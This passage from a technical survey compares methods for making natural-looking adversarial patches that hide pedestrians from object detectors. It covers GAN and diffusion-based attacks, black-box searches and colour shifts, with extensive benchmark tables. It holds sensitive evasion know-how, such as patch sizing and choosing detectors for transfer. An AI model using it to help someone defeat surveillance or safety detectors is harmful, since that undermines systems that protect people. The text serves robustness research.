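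Both patches do far more damage than the grey square, so natural-looking patches keep most of the attack's strength when the attacker has access to the detector. They lose more of it when used against a detector they were not trained on. On YOLOv4, the five GAN patches trained on other detectors average about 54, only 12 points below the grey square. On Faster R-CNN, the corresponding average is about 58, less than four points below the grey square.

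The GAN patch trained on YOLOv3tiny lowers YOLOv3's AP to 28.81, while the one trained on YOLOv3 itself lowers it only to 34.93. Both came from the same generator, so the search on YOLOv3 missed a better patch that the generator could produce. Part of the gap between GAN and noise patches may therefore be due to poor optimisation.

A patch's performance also depends on its randomly chosen starting code. In *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu and colleagues trained three patches against YOLOv4tiny from different codes. The average AP was 14.95, with a standard deviation of 4.44, so the 8.67 in the table came from an unusually good run. An attacker can train several patches and keep the best, but comparing that patch with the result of another method's single run would be unfair.

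UPC performs worst, and on Faster R-CNN, the kind of detector it was designed to attack, it does no better than a grey square. Huang and colleagues designed their patterns to cover several parts of the body, but this test used a single patch. The detector was also a different version of Faster R-CNN, built on a network called ResNet-50. In their own transfer tests, a ResNet-50 version still recognised a walking figure in 78% or 85% of images even with eight patterns on it, depending on which model they had used to train the patterns.

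The 34.93 for YOLOv3tiny in the AdvART column is the figure that Hu and colleagues gave for YOLOv3. In AdvART's table of transfer results, all four numbers in the YOLOv3tiny row also appear in Hu and colleagues' results for the patch trained on YOLOv3. This looks like a copying error, so the row is best ignored. On the other four detectors it attacked, AdvART was clearly stronger than the GAN patch on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, about equal on YOLOv4tiny and weaker on YOLOv2. The AdvART patches had a harder task, since Guesmi and colleagues trained them to withstand rotation, noise and changes of scale, while the GAN patches in this table were trained without any of these.

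DAP looks stronger than the GAN patch on three of the six detectors, but the patches may differ in size. One table lists DAP's score on YOLOv3tiny as 6.54 without simulated creases and 15.44 with them. Another table lists the same two scores for patches at scales of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, and Guesmi and colleagues equate their 0.5 with Hu and colleagues' default. If the second table is right, the fair comparison on this detector is DAP's 15.44 against the GAN patch's 10.02, which makes the GAN patch stronger.

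The summaries of these papers also use "attack success rate" in an unusual sense, to mean 100 minus the AP. DAP's 93.46% on YOLOv3tiny, for example, corresponds to an AP of 6.54. By that definition, the grey square would have a success rate of 32.48% on the same detector.

### The effect of patch size

Patch size can matter more than the choice between these methods. Hu and colleagues tested YOLOv4tiny with patches from 5% to 30% of the size of a person's box:

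| Scale | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP | 95.04 | 74.60 | 36.82 | 17.27 | 5.92 | 1.64 |

Enlarging the patch from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers AP by almost 38 points, several times the average gap between noise and GAN patches. At 0.1, the optimised picture lowers AP less than a plain grey square at 0.2, which gave 64.74. At 0.3, a naturalistic patch is stronger than the default-sized noise patch, at 3.25. An attacker who wants a natural look can therefore make up for lost strength by printing a larger patch, although this presumably attracts more attention. Hu and colleagues considered 20% suitable because it corresponds to about 30 × 40 cm on an ordinary person, which fits on a T-shirt.

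A larger patch also hides more of the body, and the table doesn't include a grey square at each size, so it can't separate that effect from the effect of the optimisation. AdvART shows a similar decline on the same detector, from 55.7 at a scale of 0.1 to 8.81 at 0.2 and 5.32 at 0.3.

The size table gives an AP of 17.27 at 0.2, but the main table gives 8.67 for what should be the same result. Hu and colleagues probably optimised the patches in the main table further for a revised version of the paper without updating the size table. The trend in the size table is more reliable than any single value in it.

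The patch's effect also depends on how much of the photograph the person fills. At a scale of 0.3, AP was 1.41 for people whose boxes took up less than a fifth of the image and 13.50 for those whose boxes took up more, so people close to the camera were harder to hide even though the patch grew in proportion. At a scale of 0.1 the order reversed, with an AP of 75.48 for the smaller figures and 55.17 for the larger ones.

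### Creases, turns and other disturbances

In the main results, software pastes the GAN patch flat and facing the camera, which favours the attack. Hu and colleagues also simulated six disturbances: rotation in the plane of the image, turning away from the camera, shifts in position, creases, partial covering and blur. Together, these raised the detector's AP from 8.67 to 63.37 for a patch trained without them, about the same as for an undisturbed grey square. Training with all six lowered the AP under disturbance only to 60.44, and it weakened the patch when there were no disturbances, raising the AP to 14.99.

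The supplement largely reverses the odd result that training with a single disturbance usually made a patch worse at withstanding it. Hu and colleagues averaged three patches for each condition, and training with the disturbance helped in five of the six cases. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but for partial covering the average AP fell from 38.57 to 30.51. The main paper's patch trained without disturbances was the lucky one with an AP of 8.67, which gave it an advantage in every comparison. The single-disturbance results are therefore weak evidence that the search overlooked better patches. The combined result still fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion about the limited latent space, although they didn't repeat it from other starting codes.

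The DAP team argued that changing pixels directly gives the optimiser more room to handle such conditions. They simulated creases by choosing points on the patch and shifting nearby pixels in a random direction, and combined this with rotation and other changes. On YOLOv3tiny, the GAN patch's score rose from 10.02 to 69.20, while DAP's rose from 6.54 to 15.44. On Faster R-CNN, the GAN patch's score rose from 42.47 to 75.1 and DAP's from 19.19 to 30.60.

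These large gaps support the claim that DAP is more robust, even allowing for some doubt about patch sizes. But they don't isolate the cause, because DAP had trained on the simulated creases used in the test and the GAN patch from Hu and colleagues had not. A fairer comparison is with the GAN patches that the DAP team retrained with noise, rotation and creases, which gave 29.82 at $\tau = 1$ and 21.53 at $\tau = 100$ on YOLOv3tiny. If those figures come from a comparable test, training caused most of the GAN patch's collapse and the generator caused a smaller part. Later trials with printed shirts include real folds and turns.

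### Searching without access to the detector

All of these methods need gradients from inside a detector. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, attacked detectors using only their outputs, including the confidence scores. Their method keeps BigGAN but replaces backpropagation with an evolution strategy, which estimates the gradient by trial. In each round the program adds $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the current latent code, generates a patch from each result and measures its loss. It then computes

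$$\tilde{\nabla} L = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Directions that raise the loss get more weight, so a step against the weighted sum should lower the loss on average. In the main experiments, $n$ was between 50 and 110.

To keep the patches natural, Lapid and colleagues set $\tau$ to 10, which is still loose. They found the generated patches often looked highly abstract, so they also added a loss term from an image classifier that favours patches resembling a chosen category.

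They used INRIA to compare their method with five other black-box attacks, each allowed 110,000 queries, and with the two white-box attacks by Hu and by Thys. Their patches covered 25% of each person's box. The next table gives the AP of five detectors. NES is an evolutionary search, like theirs, and works directly on pixels. Sparse-RS also works on pixels and was the strongest of the other black-box attacks overall.

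| Detector | No attack | White-box noise | White-box GAN | Black-box GAN | NES | Sparse-RS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 16.9 | 23.2 | 77.7 | 41.6 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 77.9 | 47.1 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 25.6 | 36.1 | 28.6 | 71.8 | 63.0 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 57.3 | 87.7 | 82.2 |

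Searching over pixels, as NES does, can in principle find stronger patches, but NES made little progress in a limited number of trials. It had to estimate 196,608 values for a patch of 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 120 in the latent code. For an attacker who can only query the detector, restricting the search to a generator's pictures can therefore make the attack stronger in practice. The smaller search space wasn't sufficient by itself, because plain random search through the same latent space gave an AP of 68.2 on Tiny-YOLOv3.

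Lapid and colleagues report the best score from eight settings for each detector. On Tiny-YOLOv4 the eight scores ranged from 16.3 to 33.3, so the typical result is weaker than the one in the table, though still well ahead of NES. The budget of 110,000 also counts candidate patches, 110 in each of 1,000 rounds. As the algorithm is written, measuring one candidate's loss requires running the detector on a whole set of photographs, and the operator of a real system might notice that much traffic.

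The attack beats both white-box methods only on L-DETR, which uses a transformer, a different kind of network from the others. On YOLOv5s it beats only the GAN patch, and on SSD-L only the noise patch, although they describe it as better than both methods on these two detectors. The two white-box attacks barely worked on L-DETR. A black-box search through the same kind of generator found a patch that lowered AP there to 57.3, so the white-box GAN attack can't have failed for lack of effective pictures.

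The eight settings also happen to test the trade-off, because the classifier term had a weight of 0.1 in four of them and 0.2 in the other four. Averaged over each group of four, the attack was weaker at the larger weight on all five detectors, by 1.4 points on YOLOv5s, 3.5 on SSD-L, 4.2 on Tiny-YOLOv3, 7.6 on Tiny-YOLOv4 and 9.0 on L-DETR. Nothing else changed between the two groups, so this is fairly good evidence that pushing a patch harder to look like a particular object weakens the attack somewhat. Lapid and colleagues conclude the opposite from separate tests on Tiny-YOLOv3, where they report that raising the weight improved the attack. It isn't obvious how to reconcile the two results.

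Their patches transferred better in most cases, but not all. A patch evolved on YOLOv5s gave 41.2 on Tiny-YOLOv3 and 57.7 on Tiny-YOLOv4, while the patch Sparse-RS made on the same detector gave 33.9 and 41.4.

### Hiding objects the patch does not cover

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested GAN patches on a harder task, hiding objects near the patch as well as the one underneath it. They attacked YOLOv3 on street scenes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and compared two ways of using a GAN.

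The first way to make patches with a GAN was to train the generator and the patch together, using a small GAN and 1,385 photographs of single flowers. At first, the patches were badly distorted and had no effect on neighbouring objects. Updating the generator twice per epoch, once to make realistic flowers and once to fool the detector, produced recognisable flowers, though the patch changed from a dandelion to a daisy during training. These patches were weaker than noise patches. The second way was to search a generator that had already been trained, as Hu and colleagues had done. This gave more realistic pictures, especially with BigGAN.

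For the main comparison, they trained each patch on 1,101 photographs and pasted it at the same place in 45 others. The AP for people, measured against human labels, was as follows:

| Patch | AP for people |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80.3 |
| Plain black square | 55.2 |
| Noise patch | 28.4 |
| BigGAN daisy, first run | 39.3 |
| BigGAN daisy, second run | 32.0 |
| Small GAN, already trained | 41.2 |
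| GAN and patch trained together | 46.0 |
| Method of Hu and colleagues, daisy | 40.4 |

The black square is the right baseline. Optimised noise lowered AP by 26.8 points more than the square did, and the better BigGAN daisy lowered it by 23.2 points more, about 87% of the noise patch's additional effect. The other daisy, made the same way, achieved only 59%. The two runs differ too much, and the 45 test photographs are too few, to measure precisely how much effectiveness a patch loses by looking natural, but the noise patch did lower AP the most.

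Pavlitskaya and colleagues also report the mean over all classes, which fell from 43.8 to between 3.4 and 4.4 with every patch. The black square alone lowered it to 4.2, so the mean is almost useless for judging the optimisation. The separate scores for cars and bicycles are no more useful, because the detector had an AP of only 7.9 for cars and 2.2 for bicycles before any attack.

### Newer detectors

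Most of these scores are for detectors that have since had several successors, so they show what the methods could do at the time rather than the present risk. The DAP paper included YOLOv7, released in 2022. DAP lowered its AP to 17.72, while the GAN patch left it at 60.78. On the older detectors, a grey square gives an AP between about 62 and 74, so the GAN patch may have done little on YOLOv7 beyond covering part of each person. The table doesn't show which detector the GAN patch was trained on, and a patch transferred from an older model would probably do badly.

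L-DETR resisted the white-box noise patch (AP 85.9) about as well as the white-box GAN patch (AP 86.6), so the GAN patch's natural look can't explain its failure against this model. The attack methods themselves seem to work better against older YOLO models.

More recent attacks have stayed effective against newer detectors partly by changing the loss. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which reports the AP of 6.95 on YOLOv9, uses a loss designed to lower confidence, distort the boxes and disrupt the step that removes overlapping ones. It also penalises fine-grained noise so that the patch blends with the texture of clothing. This is a weaker requirement than looking like a dog or a daisy, and the paper lists naturalness among its limitations and leaves patches disguised as common patterns for future work.

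## Digital tests of patches made with diffusion models

Starting in 2023, researchers making naturalistic patches replaced GANs with diffusion models, which usually make more varied and realistic pictures. It is less clear whether the patches also became stronger, because laboratories report very different scores for the same method.

### From noise and a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a picture $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

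$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value of $a_t$ falls from close to 1 at early steps, when the picture is almost clean, to close to 0 at the last step, $T$, when the picture is almost all noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise $z_T$ and works backwards. At each step it takes the network's estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, works out what the clean picture would be, and mixes that picture with slightly less of the same noise:

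$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

Suppose one number in the mixture is 1.0, $a_t$ is 0.25 and the network estimates the noise as 0.8. The clean value is then about (1.0 − 0.866 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.61. If $a$ is 0.64 at the next step, the new value is 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.97. This procedure, called DDIM, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture.

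The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. At every step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

The weight $w$ is often 7.5.

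All five attacks described here use versions of Stable Diffusion, which runs these steps on a compressed picture and then decodes the result. A 512 × 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values but only 16,384 numbers when compressed. The starting noise is therefore also a latent code, though far longer than BigGAN's 120 numbers. An attacker can change this noise, a half-noised picture, or the embedding of either the prompt or the empty prompt.

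### What each method changes

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later papers call DM-NAP. It starts with a picture generated from a prompt such as "dog". In each round, the program adds noise up to the halfway step, removes it in three denoising steps with the same prompt, and pastes the result onto the people in the training photographs. It then uses the detector's gradient to update the picture the round started with. The added noise gives the search more directions to try, while the denoising pulls the picture back towards an ordinary dog. With noise below about 30% of the full range, the results resembled GAN patches. Above about 70%, the gradient vanished.

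The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes about 4.1 GB of memory per step plus a fixed 6.2 GB, according to the appendix to the 2025 version of *Diffusion to Confusion*. A 24 GB graphics card can therefore handle only four steps. The 2025 version avoids storing the intermediate results. It also adds up the gradients from all 614 training photographs before each pass back through the diffusion model, which raised the speed from about 1 photograph a second to 31.

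In AdvLogo, Miao and colleagues keep the prompt fixed at "a dog, 8k" and change the starting noise and the empty prompt's embedding at the first denoising step. The model is designed for normally distributed noise, and changing individual values can spoil the picture. They therefore use a Fourier transform to express the noise as a sum of waves and adjust those waves, which spreads each change over all of the noise.

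They save memory by treating the network's noise estimates after the first step as constants. Each later step then multiplies the gradient by a known factor, and the factors cancel:

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{T-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{a_0}{a_1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a_1}{a_2}}\cdots\sqrt{\frac{a_{T-2}}{a_{T-1}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_{T-1}}}$$

since $a_0 = 1$. The approximation ignores how a change in the noise would alter the network's later estimates, so the search follows only a rough gradient.

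Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPatch*, use a similar shortcut but start from a picture chosen by the attacker. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists the method under its other name, BadPatch. The program runs the denoising in reverse to find noise that leads to the chosen picture, then adjusts the empty prompt's embedding at each step until the model reproduces the picture almost exactly. The attack then changes the half-noised version of the picture, moving no value by more than 0.5. A mask confines the changes to the outline of the object, so the patch doesn't have to be square. The loss averages over all detected people wearing the patch, whereas Hu and colleagues' loss uses only the strongest box in each photograph.

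PG-ECAP aims for a patch that suits its surroundings. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, describe a place in the prompt, such as "a picture full of leaf-like green colors" for a forest, and change the starting noise. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + 5\,L_{\text{prompt}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{latent}}$$

The prompt term penalises changes in how the network links parts of the picture to words in the prompt. The latent term penalises changes in the numbers that make up the compressed picture, using $1 - e^{-d^2}$ for a number that changes by $d$. This never exceeds 1, so if the program averages it over all the numbers, the term adds at most 0.1 to the loss and hardly grows once the picture has changed a lot. The prompt term presumably does more to limit changes to the picture.

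The last of the five is Diff-NAT, by Yan and colleagues, which also changes the prompt.

| Method | What the search changes | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DM-NAP | The picture, noised and denoised in every round | The prompt |
| AdvLogo | The starting noise and the empty prompt's embedding at one step | The prompt |
| DiffPatch | A half-noised version of a chosen picture, within a limit | The caption and, after fitting, the empty prompt's embeddings |
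| PG-ECAP | The starting noise, with penalties for drifting | The prompt |
| Diff-NAT | The starting noise and the embedding of the word "dog" | The rest of the prompt |

### Attack strength before Diff-NAT

On the six detectors that Hu and colleagues tested, DM-NAP lowered AP by an average of 3.6 points more than the GAN patch. On YOLOv4, AP was 14.47 with DM-NAP and 22.63 with the GAN patch, but on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny DM-NAP's advantage was less than half a point, far smaller than the variation between GAN patches that started from different codes.

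The better generator didn't clearly improve transfer between detectors. When both methods were trained on YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN patch averaged 36.99 over nine detectors and DM-NAP averaged 38.35, where a lower score means a stronger attack. Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their DM-NAP patches attack more strongly across models. Training DM-NAP on all nine detectors at once lowered its average to 32.35. The 2019 noise patch, trained only on YOLOv2, averaged 19.86.

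AdvLogo's results on YOLOv2 show the separate effects of changing the noise and the empty prompt's embedding. The unoptimised dog patch gave an AP of 67.52. Changing only the embedding lowered this to 61.40, changing only the noise lowered it to 39.82, and changing both lowered it to 37.60. Changing the embedding as well as the noise therefore added little to the attack on the training detector, but it helped much more on the other six, lowering their average AP from 55.42 to 44.13.

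PG-ECAP averaged 27.09 over six detectors, compared with 28.69 for DAP, 34.24 for the GAN patch and 66.02 for a grey square, but it was the strongest attack on only three of them. On YOLOv5, for example, the GAN patch scored 5.95 and PG-ECAP 16.00. Li and colleagues also report that the patch transfers well from YOLOv4, since it averaged 41.75 on three other detectors and 40.76 on YOLOv4 itself. But these figures are close mainly because the attack on YOLOv4 was weak.

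Three experiments varied only how strictly the patch had to keep to its original subject. Dropping the prompt during DM-NAP's updates made the patch lose its natural look but lowered YOLOv4-tiny's AP only from 8.45 to 8.21, so requiring the patch to look like a dog barely weakened the attack in that test. Li and colleagues found a clearer trade-off for PG-ECAP, with larger penalty weights giving more natural but weaker patches.

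Wang and colleagues also found a drawback when they reused a finished DiffPatch as the reference picture for a second round. They measured resemblance with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description.

| Detector | Attack success, one round → two (%) | Match to description, one round → two (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9 → 86.1 | 77.1 → 72.1 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5 → 79.1 | 77.6 → 69.4 |
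| YOLOv5s | 65.6 → 69.9 | 73.2 → 60.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 38.5 | 72.9 → 60.8 |

The second round gained between one and four points but made the picture match its description much less closely. An attacker who values stealth would probably stop after one round, though a lower CLIP score doesn't necessarily mean that people would notice anything.

### Diff-NAT and its adjustable prompt

Diff-NAT alternates between changing the embedding of "dog" and changing the starting noise, so the search can leave its starting category. Yan and colleagues optimize the embedding for 15 epochs at a time and the noise for 200, for 630 epochs in total. They use Hu and colleagues' detection loss without total variation. The loss has no term for naturalness, so how natural the patches look depends on the diffusion model and on a limit to the noise.

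The word's embedding takes ordinary steps against the gradient, as the latent code does in the GAN method. For the noise, the program keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and uses only the sign of each entry:

$$g \leftarrow g + \frac{\nabla L}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}, \qquad z_T \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z_T - 0.02\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\, -0.2,\, 0.2\big)$$

Every number in the noise therefore moves by 0.02 at a time, whatever its gradient. As printed, the clip would keep the numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. This is probably a mistake, because about 84% of ordinary starting noise lies outside that range, and clipping it would leave the model with very little noise to turn into a picture. The limit presumably applies to how far each number may move from its starting value.

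The next table gives the AP on INRIA for a Diff-NAT patch trained on the detector in each row. Scores on the training detector are in bold.

| Trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv2 | **4.37** | 50.97 | 20.27 | 30.08 | 26.00 | 42.03 |
| YOLOv3 | 30.06 | **22.87** | 24.53 | 24.58 | 39.50 | 41.00 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 23.55 | 50.95 | **5.63** | 38.64 | 18.64 | 51.33 |
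| YOLOv4 | 49.31 | 53.19 | 40.56 | **13.71** | 50.40 | 49.71 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 24.07 | 49.67 | 9.62 | 57.58 | **9.64** | 49.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.14 | 33.57 | 24.14 | 37.68 | 30.12 | **31.99** |

Diff-NAT's patches give an average AP of 14.7 on the detector they were trained on and 36.6 on the others. In Yan and colleagues' comparison with seven other naturalistic methods, Diff-NAT has the lowest AP in all six white-box tests and in 19 of the 30 transfer tests. It transfers poorly to YOLOv3, where the GAN patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny gives an AP of 28.81 and Diff-NAT's gives 50.95.

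Diff-NAT's white-box lead on YOLOv4-tiny is doubtful. Yan and colleagues report an AP of 23.70 for the GAN patch and 23.15 for DM-NAP, but the original papers report 8.67 and 8.45, both lower than Diff-NAT's 9.64. Yan and colleagues' scores for these two patches on the other five detectors closely match the originally published ones, so a general difference in test conditions can't easily explain the gap.

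AdvLogo also does much worse in this comparison than in its own paper, with a score of 78.17 on YOLOv4-tiny instead of 22.51. A plain grey square did better than that in Hu and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference could be due to patch size if Yan and colleagues ran AdvLogo at their own 256 × 256 pixels instead of its 512 × 512, since the larger size greatly strengthened their own fixed-prompt attack.

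They also tried patches on three other sets of photographs. The lowest AP in each column is in bold.

| Method | COCO, YOLOv3 | COCO, YOLOv4 | CCTV, YOLOv3 | CCTV, YOLOv4 | Own photographs, YOLOv3 | Own photographs, YOLOv4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAN patch | 35.24 | 33.56 | 27.71 | 5.87 | 34.76 | 13.79 |
| AdvLogo | 42.88 | 50.51 | 31.36 | 35.59 | 45.11 | 49.70 |
| DM-NAP | 35.57 | 28.32 | 14.37 | 5.00 | 27.23 | 10.68 |
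| Diff-NAT | **32.03** | **25.79** | **13.87** | **3.45** | **18.14** | **10.24** |

Diff-NAT comes first in all six columns, though it leads DM-NAP by less than four points in five of them. The results suggest that the patches exploit the detector and not just something peculiar to INRIA. The comparison doesn't include a grey square as a control, so it isn't clear how much of the very low AP on the CCTV images comes from the optimisation.

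In an ablation on YOLOv3, changing only the word gave an AP of 32.97 and changing only the noise gave 56.53, compared with 22.87 for the full method. Most of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from changing the word. But the two searches didn't have equal freedom, because the method limits changes to the noise and has no stated limit on changes to the word's embedding.

Among the fixed prompts at 512 × 512 pixels, the patch of a cat stretching on a windowsill scored 53.88, a much weaker result than the dog patch's 24.24, so a subject that seems similar to a successful one can still produce a weak patch. Letting the word change needn't make the patch look less natural, because in a survey of 45 people, Diff-NAT's patch for YOLOv3 got more votes for naturalness than any other patch shown.

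### Comparison with noise patches

Diff-NAT does not compare its patches with noise patches. Its AP of 22.87 on YOLOv3 is almost the same as the 22.51 that Hu and colleagues reported for the 2019 noise patch, but that patch was trained on YOLOv2. A noise patch trained on YOLOv3 itself should lower AP further, and Miao and colleagues got 13.89 with one.

The following table compares Diff-NAT and DM-NAP with three sets of results for patches optimised pixel by pixel. TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, is only mildly constrained in colour and smoothness. Every score is for a patch trained on the detector in its row, except those for the 2019 patch.

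| Detector | 2019 noise patch, trained on YOLOv2 | Noise patch, retrained by Miao and colleagues | TriPatch | DM-NAP | Diff-NAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 5.66 | 0.89 | 11.62 | 4.37 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 13.89 | 11.98 | 28.53 | 22.87 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | – | 2.15 | 8.31 | 5.63 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 19.67 | 18.87 | 14.47 | 13.71 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25 | 14.50 | – | 8.45 | 9.64 |
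| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 8.62 | 28.40 | 37.81 | 31.99 |

Diff-NAT has a lower AP than the retrained noise patch on three of five detectors, and a lower AP than TriPatch only on YOLOv4. On the five detectors that both methods attacked, TriPatch has an average AP of 12.5 and Diff-NAT 15.7. Choosing the best naturalistic patch therefore seems to weaken a white-box attack by only a few AP points, at least against older YOLO models. On Faster R-CNN, the retrained noise patch is much stronger, with an AP of 8.62 compared with 31.99 for Diff-NAT.

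Transfer gives a different result. When each patch attacks the other four of those five detectors, TriPatch has an average AP of 17.3 and Diff-NAT 37.1. Comparing only the patches trained on YOLOv2 is closer to the 2019 test. On the other detectors in the table, the 2019 patch averages 17.4 and Diff-NAT 33.9. But Miao and colleagues' own noise patch for YOLOv2 transferred much less well, with an AP of 48.49 on YOLOv4 compared with 12.89 for the 2019 patch. On the four detectors with figures for both, their patch averages 38.1 and Diff-NAT 37.3. So whether Diff-NAT transfers worse than a 2019-style noise patch depends on which noise patch it is compared with.

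These differences are only approximate, because they compare results from different laboratories. For example, the GAN method's AP on YOLOv4 is 22.63 in Hu and colleagues' paper, 64.16 in Li and colleagues' and 72.53 in Miao and colleagues', even though the patch was trained on YOLOv4 each time. Li and colleagues don't set the clean score to 100 (it is 91.5 for YOLOv5), but this can't account for a gap of 40 points. Researchers may spend less effort finding good settings for a rival's method than for their own.

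TriPatch's comparison has a similar problem. Its scores for the 2019 method match Miao and colleagues' white-box results on four detectors and Hu and colleagues' transfer results on YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN. The comparison therefore appears to mix white-box and transfer results, so TriPatch's advantage over a properly trained noise patch is uncertain. On Faster R-CNN, TriPatch's score of 28.40 beats the 39.41 it lists for the 2019 method, but not the 8.62 that Miao and colleagues obtained.

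Tests within one laboratory avoid some of these problems. Miao and colleagues trained patches on each of seven detectors. On the detector used for training, the noise patch averaged 13.0, AdvLogo 34.5 and the GAN patch 57.4. On the other detectors, the averages were 46.8, 47.9 and 60.0. The large white-box gap between the noise patch and AdvLogo is credible because AdvLogo is their own method and it did worse. The near-tie in transfer suggests that a naturalistic patch may be almost as effective as an older noise patch against an unknown detector. The GAN figures are less trustworthy because they are so far from the original ones.

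*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested existing attacks rather than promoting a new one. Without any defence, the 2019 noise method gave an AP of 33.89 and T-SEA, a 2023 noise method designed for transfer, gave 36.57. The GAN patch gave 73.48 and DM-NAP 71.23. At that level, the naturalistic patches may do little more than an ordinary picture, since Lin and colleagues got an average of 66.21 from an unoptimised one. This benchmark is the best evidence that the gap between DM-NAP and the noise methods was still wide, but it predates Diff-NAT. Diff-NAT has probably narrowed the white-box gap on the older YOLO detectors, but there is no good evidence that it transfers as well as the strongest noise methods.

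### Tests on newer detectors

The six detectors used to test Diff-NAT date from 2020 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested DiffPatch on more recent ones, including YOLOv10s, YOLOv12s and RT-DETR, a fast detector that uses a transformer. They report attack success rates, so a higher number here means a stronger attack.

| Detector | Grey patch (%) | T-SEA noise patch, trained on YOLOv4-tiny (%) | DiffPatch, trained on YOLOv4-tiny (%) | DiffPatch, trained on this detector (%) |
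| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv10s | 13.2 | 61.1 | 27.8 | 66.1 |
| YOLOv12s | 12.3 | 62.1 | 21.0 | 63.7 |
| RT-DETR | 16.5 | 32.1 | 46.5 | 56.3 |

On the two YOLO models, a noise patch trained on a much older detector did almost as well as a DiffPatch trained on the detector under attack. DiffPatch transferred badly to YOLOv12s, where even its unoptimised reference picture had a success rate of 17.4%. On RT-DETR, however, DiffPatch transferred better than the noise patch. Across the ten detectors that neither was trained on, T-SEA averaged 44.1% and DiffPatch 38.1%, although DiffPatch did better on six of them.

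A patch's success also depends on which detector it was trained on. A DiffPatch trained on DETR, an earlier transformer detector, succeeded on 64.2% of YOLOv3's targets, while one trained on YOLOv3 succeeded on only 38.6% of DETR's, barely more than the grey patch's 34.4%. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on roadside cameras, found a similar imbalance. Patches trained on a transformer detector succeeded on YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches trained on YOLO models succeeded on the transformer between 16% and 62% of the time. Against Faster R-CNN, the YOLO patches succeeded at most 30% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera runs may therefore do better by training on a transformer, whatever the patch looks like.

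Newer models are not always harder to fool. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the average AP under attack rose with each YOLO version tested, from 21.73 for YOLOv2 to 65.14 for YOLOv7, but was only 4.56 for Deformable DETR, a transformer. TriPatch lowered YOLOv8's AP to 7.42 when trained on that detector. No comparable figure exists for Diff-NAT on a detector of that generation.

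Some of the latest work doesn't use a diffusion model. *AdvTiles* (August 2026) builds camouflage clothing out of small tiles and searches over both the pattern on each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. Clothing covers much more of the body than a patch on the chest, so this result doesn't establish that searching over tiles works better than searching with a diffusion model.

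## Digital tests of coloured films and colour filters

An attacker can also fool a model by changing only an image's colours, either in software or with a film over the lens. Nearly all digital tests of these attacks use classifiers and report attack success rates, which can't be compared with the AP figures for patches.

### Hue shifts and region-by-region recolouring

People name things mainly by shape, so a ship painted purple is still a ship. Starting from that observation, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a classifier would also ignore a change of colour. Their program describes each pixel by its hue $H$ (a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation $S$ (how vivid it is) and its value $V$ (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). It then shifts every pixel in the image by the same two amounts:

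$$H' = (H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \min(\max(S+\delta_S,\,0),\,1), \qquad V' = V$$

An orange pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 has a hue of 20 degrees. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees, to 200 degrees, turns the pixel sky blue, with red 50, green 150 and blue 200.

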